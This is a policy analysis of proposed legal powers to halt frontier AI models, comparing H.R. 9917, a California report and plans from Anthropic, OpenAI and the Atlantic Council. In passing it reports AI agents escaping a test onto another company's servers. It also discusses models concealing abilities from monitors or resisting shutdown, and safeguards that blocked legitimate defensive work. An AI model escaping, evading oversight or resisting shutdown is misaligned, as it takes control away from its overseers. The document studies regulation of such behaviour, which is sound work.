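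A developer's staff can keep using a model that is barred from release, unless the bar also covers internal use. Companies already use models internally before releasing them. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before deploying it. The most worrying use is AI research. If a barred model helps build a stronger one, the developer may have a far more dangerous model by the time the bar ends, and few outsiders will have seen either.

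A ban on release could even speed up a company's research. Serving customers takes a lot of computing power, and a company that loses those customers could use some of its chips for research instead. But it would also lose the income that pays for the chips, so a long ban would probably slow its research.

Some laws have begun to address internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models, but it does not let the state stop that use. The independent scientists who advise the Commission worry that many incidents go unreported, which would leave officials unaware of dangers they might need to stop.

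Companies themselves can stop internal use quickly. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A law could require every frontier developer to do something similar. But OpenAI's rule depends on the company's own monitoring, which did not cover the tests that went wrong in July.

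### How far behind are the open-weight models?

If a government takes a model away from the public, people can switch to another one. How much this matters depends on how soon anyone can download a comparable model.

HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarizes in Japanese a December 2026 analysis by the AI engineer Sebastian Raschka of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed set of benchmarks, then counts the days between that model's release and the day the open model's weights became public. By this measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and most of the others were two to six months behind.

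The gap between open-weight and closed models is smallest on the day an open-weight model comes out, and it grows until a better open-weight model is released. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it had matched, was 93 days old. The best downloadable model is therefore usually further behind than the release-day figures suggest.

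Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

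These estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the Chinese model Kimi K3 was probably about six months behind when it appeared in July, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

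A general score also doesn't reliably show how serious any one danger is. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still much better at hacking.

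### Why nobody can recall the copies

A halt order to Moonshot could shut down its own service, but not the copies of its models that other people have downloaded. Other businesses also sell access to open-weight models. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* notes that DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) for one of its open-weight models, while the cheapest independent provider charges $0.18. A government would have to find each provider and order it to stop, in every country where it operates.

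Users can easily switch models, as Hugging Face did during the July attack. Its staff tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, so the staff used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. An attacker whose hosted model stopped working could do the same.

There is some evidence that interventions push people towards Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, use of the top American companies' models rose by two-thirds between May and June, while use of the top Chinese ones tripled. Hindustan Times partly attributes the shift to Washington's unpredictable decisions about access. Fable 5 was also unavailable for much of June. Price is another likely reason, since a typical test task cost $2.75 with Fable and $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model.

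The best open-weight models are also hard to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it requires at least eight of the most advanced chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. Most people who want a strong open-weight model therefore have to rent one from a cloud company, though a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can buy the hardware.

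### If China does not stop

In response to Kimi K3, Sacks argued that the US should not slow AI down with excessive regulation. If American companies hold back their models and Chinese companies do not, the Chinese companies will gain customers, and China's military may eventually have better AI than America's. Developers that American officials cannot control would still release models with the same dangerous abilities.

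Competition with China is a weaker objection to a bar on release than to a pause on training. A developer that cannot sell a model can still improve it, and the American government can still use it, so the US need not fall behind technically. This continued internal use makes a bar on release less safe, but it also means the bar would do less to weaken the US against China. The US would mainly lose income and foreign customers.

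A country that is ahead can also use some of its lead for safety work. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so Epoch's four months is a rough estimate of the American lead, though companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased models. A four-month lead is long enough for a six-week delay, but not for the one or two years of extra safety work that Amodei has in mind, which would need a larger lead or an agreement with China.

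Each day that American companies delay a release may shorten their lead by less than a day, because the delay might slow Chinese developers too. Those developers learn partly from American models, and they cannot distil a model without access to it. For example, thezvi thinks distillation from Claude, probably including Fable, clearly contributed to Kimi K3. Nobody has measured how much holding back a release would slow Chinese developers.

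Export controls on chips could make the lead last longer. They have not stopped Chinese companies, which struggle to get enough computing power and have responded partly by building more efficient models. thezvi considers it self-defeating to react to a strong Chinese model by selling China the chips to build better ones. But the controls probably make China less willing to cooperate, which is a drawback if the aim is an agreement.

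Any agreement would need verification. Chip tracking, which Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, could reveal large training runs. A promise not to release certain models would be easier to check, because everyone can see a public release. Secret use of those models would be much harder to detect, since a data centre running a banned model may look like one running a permitted model.

China may also want some limits for its own sake. Its hospitals and banks are vulnerable to cyberattacks too, and its government, which insists on approving what chatbots tell the public, has little reason to want AI that nobody can control. Moonshot's decision to limit its model's hacking skills suggests that at least one Chinese developer takes misuse seriously. All this makes an agreement on a few shared dangers more plausible than a general slowdown, though it doesn't show that Beijing would accept inspections.

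### What governments have agreed so far

International efforts in late 2026 are still mostly statements of principle. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

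Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

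The G20 includes both the US and China, so the compact could bring in the two most important countries missing from the Paris Call. That will be difficult while Trump rejects the idea of slowing AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. If the talks take a long time, Britain could remain without any general power to halt a model.

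The shared alerts may prove to be the most useful promise so far. If one company's agents escape through a flaw in widely used software, other companies can check for the same flaw before their next tests. Sharing alerts would help with dangers inside companies, which a ban on release does not address, and it does not require anyone to agree on when to stop.

### What a halt on release can still achieve

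A halt can limit the scale of a harm even if it cannot end it. Suppose 10,000 people are misusing a hosted model, and after the halt 9,000 give up or switch to a weaker model, while 1,000 find an equally good substitute. The halt might then prevent most of the damage from fraud or harassment, but if they were trying to make a pathogen that one person could make, the remaining 1,000 might be enough to cause the whole disaster. A halt also works well against a fault specific to one model, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, because people who switch to another model usually no longer encounter it.

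Halting a release can also give defenders time to make repairs, up to about the length of the open-weight lag. If downloadable models will match a new model in four months, withholding it from the first day gives defenders up to four months, and withdrawing it after three months gives them up to one. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about a sixth of a four-month lag.

If a release is delayed, defenders have to use the time to install fixes as well as write them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Holding back a stronger model does not prevent attacks that open-weight models can already carry out.

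The possibility of a halt may also lead developers to test more before release. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, and a halt after release would cost its developer 60. The expected cost is 6. A test that costs 2 and finds half of these faults in time to fix them saves 3 on average, so it is worth running. If nobody could halt the model, the developer would have less reason to pay for the test.

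The same threat can discourage a company from looking for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed theirs publicly before the Commission made its formal requests. Anthropic found its first three cases only by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A company that expected to lose its main product over such a discovery might decide not to search, or might keep its strongest models in-house, where a halt on release would not apply.

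## How should a power to halt AI be limited?

A government can misuse its power to halt dangerous AI models by blocking a harmless one from a company that has displeased it. The American proposals of 2026 differ mostly in what officials must show before they act, how long an order can last and who can overturn it.

### Power without clear limits

Much of the argument against a halt power comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Inserra (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, argues that regulating generative AI can restrict how people express themselves because it is a tool for making art and arguments. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, adds that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, and that setting limits on this power is as urgent as regulating the companies.

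Officials could misuse such a power without issuing an order. Suppose a company's chatbot criticises the president's budget, and a week later an official calls to say he is worried about the model's safety. The company might retrain the chatbot to criticise the president less, and no court would review the call.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell punishment from caution. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, as the Atlantic Council recounts. Three months later the Commerce Department shut down its newest models. Frazier (2026), writing the next day in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, saw the shutdown as an example of the old problem of how to constrain arbitrary power. Amazon's warning offers an innocent explanation, and nobody has shown that the shutdown was retaliation.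 But Commerce had published no criteria for restricting a model, so outsiders had no standard for judging its decision. The lack of criteria also hurts honest officials, who can't prove that they treated a company like any other.

By July, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) was suggesting that the government's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", a licensing agency like the one that approves medicines. This is a major concession from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The paper seems right in at least one respect, because the FDA gives a drug company its reasons for a rejection and the company can ask for a hearing.

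### Would a halt order be a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is an official order that stops speech before anyone hears it, and American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed publication would endanger national security.

It is unclear how far this doctrine protects AI models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs. One of the closest precedents is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an export-control case in which a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not make a scholar get a licence before publishing encryption code. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case,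 and the government loosened its rules, so the question stayed open.

The procedure for issuing an order matters as well as the reason for it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. It held that a censor must promptly go to court and prove its case, and may hold up the film only briefly before the court rules. The Supreme Court later relaxed these requirements for permit rules that don't depend on what people say, such as rules for using a park. Those rules must still give officials standards clear enough for a judge to apply.

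Companies also have a right to fair procedure before the government takes their property, except in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago did not need to hold a hearing before seizing and destroying poultry that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. An immediate halt order therefore has a fair chance of surviving in court if it addresses a real emergency and a prompt hearing follows.

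### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring that ability.

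The bill before the U.S. Congress covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exclude every new model, such as Fable 5, which was three days old when Commerce shut it down, because a new model has no revenue from the year before. Lieu and Moran probably meant revenue from all such systems. The Secretary could correct the definition, which the bill requires the department to update within 90 days and then every year.

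The Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system conceals an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down
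- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

This list is too narrow in one way. If attackers used a model to break into hospitals, officials might have to wait until 10 people had died or the damage reached $100 million, unless they stretched the definition of loss of control. The list is also too broad, because only the second kind of incident requires any harm. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files without being asked, to free up space, has arguably pursued an unintended goal. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so officials could not shut down a whole model over a few files, but they might use the incident to demand a less drastic measure.

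The Secretary must also determine that the incident "has occurred". The bill mentions credible risk only in discussing which graded measures companies should be able to take, although Brad Carson, whose organisation supports the bill, describes it as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Amazon's researchers harmed nobody when they got past Fable 5's safeguards, so their findings would probably not have justified an order, even though Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problem behind that model's shutdown. Congress could fix this by also allowing orders against an imminent incident, on stronger evidence than it requires for one that has already happened.

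The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but the bill sets no standard of proof. The company then has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company must obey the order in the meantime. It also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The court has no deadline, so a bad order could last through the months when the model was worth the most.

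The order has no expiry date, and the bill gives the company no set procedure for getting its model back into service. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. Freedom-of-information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit, so the public might never see the evidence behind an order.

A company that defies an order can be fined up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would soon ruin it. One that earns $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could keep a dangerous model running by paying about 15% of its revenue. The Attorney General can also ask a court to enforce the law, which is probably the more effective threat against a very large company.

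In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer says the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum and then stop competing on safety. The article also raises the concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. That seems unfair, because the sponsors' copy of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

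### Incidents that begin in tests

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The exclusion makes sense up to a point, because testers try to provoke models into hiding their abilities or resisting shutdown, and a company that risked a federal order whenever they succeeded would soon test less.

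But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack also involved an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI could argue on both grounds that the law did not apply. Homeland Security could reply that the test ended when the agents reached someone else's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI might win.

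A better rule would exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. The exemption would then cover a model that lies to its testers but not one that breaks into another company's servers. To cover unreleased models, Congress would also have to extend the bill to internal deployment.

The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

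### California's second attempt

California nearly enacted a shutdown law in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. According to the California Assembly's summary, it would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee the development of large models. The bill left the decision to shut down a model to the company, or to a court if the attorney general sued over a violation.

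Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public" (quoted in TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*). Two years later he partly changed his mind. His order of 18 September asked state agencies how to require a kill switch, among other measures from the bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

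The agencies' November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes further than SB 1047 by proposing that state officials be able to order a shutdown themselves. CalMatters reports that the company would first have to contain the danger, and the state would step in if it refused. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it.

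Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance. These limits are better than those in H.R. 9917, and the state could act before anyone died. But the rule for lifting an order needs more work. A hosted model poses no imminent danger while it is switched off, so a company could argue that the order should end as soon as the company complied. A statute should instead keep the order in force until the model could be switched back on without the danger returning.

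The report also supports the halt power with better information. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Newsom's order sought to add loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face attack to the list of critical safety incidents. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Companies would have to show that their shutdown procedures work, including the ability to stop training and disable AI agents, with help from cloud providers. Independent bodies would regularly test these procedures, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, although the report concedes that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable.

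A shutdown ordered by California could affect users everywhere, because several of the largest AI companies are based in the state. That would give a governor a great deal of power, and Newsom is a likely presidential candidate who could gain from a dramatic confrontation with an AI company. He leaves office soon, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, which would reach well beyond emergencies. None of these proposals has legal force yet, and Congress might override them. One bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers.

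### Anthropic's four violations

Anthropic (2026) published its own framework in June, days before Commerce shut down its models. It offers legislators several options, including an agency that could act when it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
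4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, even with its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The first violation should be the easiest to prove, like TikTok's missing risk assessment in the EU.

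Anthropic also suggests limits that address much of Cato's complaint. The agency could not act on its own opinion of a model's risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. It might have to sue for any remedy, much as the Supreme Court required of Maryland's film censors. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose an order that lapsed after a set period unless a court upheld it.

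These limits could also stop the government from acting when it should. Suppose an evaluator clears a model in March, and in April intelligence agencies discover that attackers are using it against power stations. The company has met every requirement, so there is no violation until it or an evaluator reassesses the risk. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) from ARI, Carson's organisation, would give the government an emergency power for imminent threats that existing standards do not cover, subject to prompt review by a court.

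AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* criticizes a different plan, arguing that licensing reduces the number of competitors and makes their products more alike. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers of models that take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Those thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but a newcomer would face the framework's full cost just as it began to compete with Anthropic.

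### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's plan from the same month, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would make the federal testing body, CAISI, the main evaluator of frontier models. In a critique with the same title, Khan (2026) explains that evaluation would be mandatory before release, but CAISI could not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a result.

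Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. She also thinks Congress might override state laws years before the methods needed for the federal system exist, leaving neither in operation during that time.

One advantage of this plan over the others is that it gives officials no veto to abuse. If a company released a model despite a bad evaluation and was later sued, the evaluation would also be strong evidence against the company, and OpenAI does not ask for blanket immunity. The threat of such a lawsuit might deter the careless release of a model that could cause ordinary damage, but it would do much less to prevent a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

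### The Atlantic Council's three reforms

The Atlantic Council would separate the people who judge a model from those who restrict it. CAISI would assess the danger, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could act only on a written finding from CAISI. This is a sensible check, but both bodies belong to Commerce, so one secretary could pressure both. CAISI is also underfunded and has no confirmed director.

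A second reform is to publish the criteria for restricting a model and then write them into law. They would define which capabilities lead to a review, what separates a fixable bug from a national emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The Atlantic Council adds that the thresholds should not depend on information companies volunteer, because companies might then stop sharing it.

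Under the third reform, the government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" to issue an emergency order, and would send that finding to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

An expiry date is probably the best single protection against a vague order that officials forget or prefer not to revisit. But requiring evidence of ongoing harm for renewal could work badly. Nobody can use a model for attacks while it is off, so there may be no new evidence of harm even if the fault is still there. Evidence that the company has not fixed the fault should be enough. The requirement of ongoing harm also has the same weakness as H.R. 9917, because officials might have to wait for a disaster they could have prevented.

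### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators can ground a plane before anyone proves what is wrong with it, but they still have to decide how much evidence justifies grounding it. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent pilots instructions and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

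A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day and the EU the day after that. On 12 March the FAA still saw no basis for grounding the plane, but it grounded it on 13 March after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the two crashes.

The FAA already had the power to ground the plane and an estimate of the danger, so a better legal trigger would not have helped by itself. A law could require officials to explain in writing why they are not acting once estimated harm passes a set level. None of the main AI proposals includes this requirement.

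The grounding had no fixed end date, but the conditions for lifting it were clear. The FAA published its proposed fixes for public comment and lifted the order on 18 November 2020, 20 months after it began. Airlines had to install software that compared two sensors and could no longer overpower the pilot. They also had to change some wiring, test-fly each plane and train pilots in a simulator. Other regulators decided separately. The EU let the plane return in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

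An AI model is harder to clear for return to use. Engineers could trace the crashes to one piece of software and check the repair against existing safety standards. But a developer can train a model to refuse one dangerous request without knowing whether it will refuse the next, and there are few agreed standards for how safe a model must be. If Congress gives officials the power to halt models, it should also require them to name the tests a model has to pass.

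### The suspension of Cruise

In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended a system much more like an AI model. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet.

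On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging.

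The DMV's second reason, that the company had misled it, would be useful in an AI law. Officials who depend on a company for most of their information cannot judge a model's safety if the company misleads them, and a false statement is often easier to prove than a danger. But the dispute over the video shows that a halt on this ground also needs a quick hearing, because officials can mistake a bad connection for deceit.

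The suspension was also partial, since Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. This let it keep working on the fault with less risk to the public. An AI company could similarly keep testing a suspended model under supervision, if the test environment was secure.

The DMV set no time limit on the suspension. It told Cruise what steps to take before applying to get its permits back, and reserved the right to decide when Cruise had done enough. Cruise resumed supervised driving in 2024 but never got its driverless permits back. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and cost of expanding it in a competitive market. The suspension was probably not the only cause, but the case shows that an open-ended halt can become permanent without any official deciding that it should.

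### The proposals side by side

| | H.R. 9917 | California report | Anthropic | OpenAI | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A listed incident outside testing | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control | One of four violations | None, only an evaluation before release | Broad, ongoing harm |
| **Standard of proof** | None stated | Compelling evidence, according to UA.News | Proof of the violation, in court under one option | None | A written finding |
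| **Decision-maker** | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | An agency, or a court at its request | The developer | Export-control bureau, after a finding by CAISI |
| **Duration** | No limit | Until the imminent danger passes | Until the developer corrects the violation, or a set period for temporary orders | No order | 30 days, renewable |
| **Appeal** | To the Secretary within 48 hours, to a court within 60 days | To a court, which can suspend the order | Fast court review | Nothing to appeal | A published process, details undecided |
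| **Route back to service** | None set | Officials lift the order | Correct the violation | Not needed | The order expires |

| Proposal | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Officials could keep a model off indefinitely to punish its maker. | Orders must be proportionate and a court can review them, but an expiry date would help more. |
| California report | One state could switch off a model for everyone. | Congress has passed no alternative, and could replace the state's power if it did. |
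| Anthropic | The agency could not act on its own evidence of danger. | Congress could add an emergency power like ARI's, with prompt court review. |
| OpenAI | A developer could release a model that had done badly in its evaluation. | The result would count against the developer in court, and officials would have no veto to abuse. |
| Atlantic Council | The harm would already be under way before officials could act. | Congress could also allow orders against imminent harm, on stronger evidence. |
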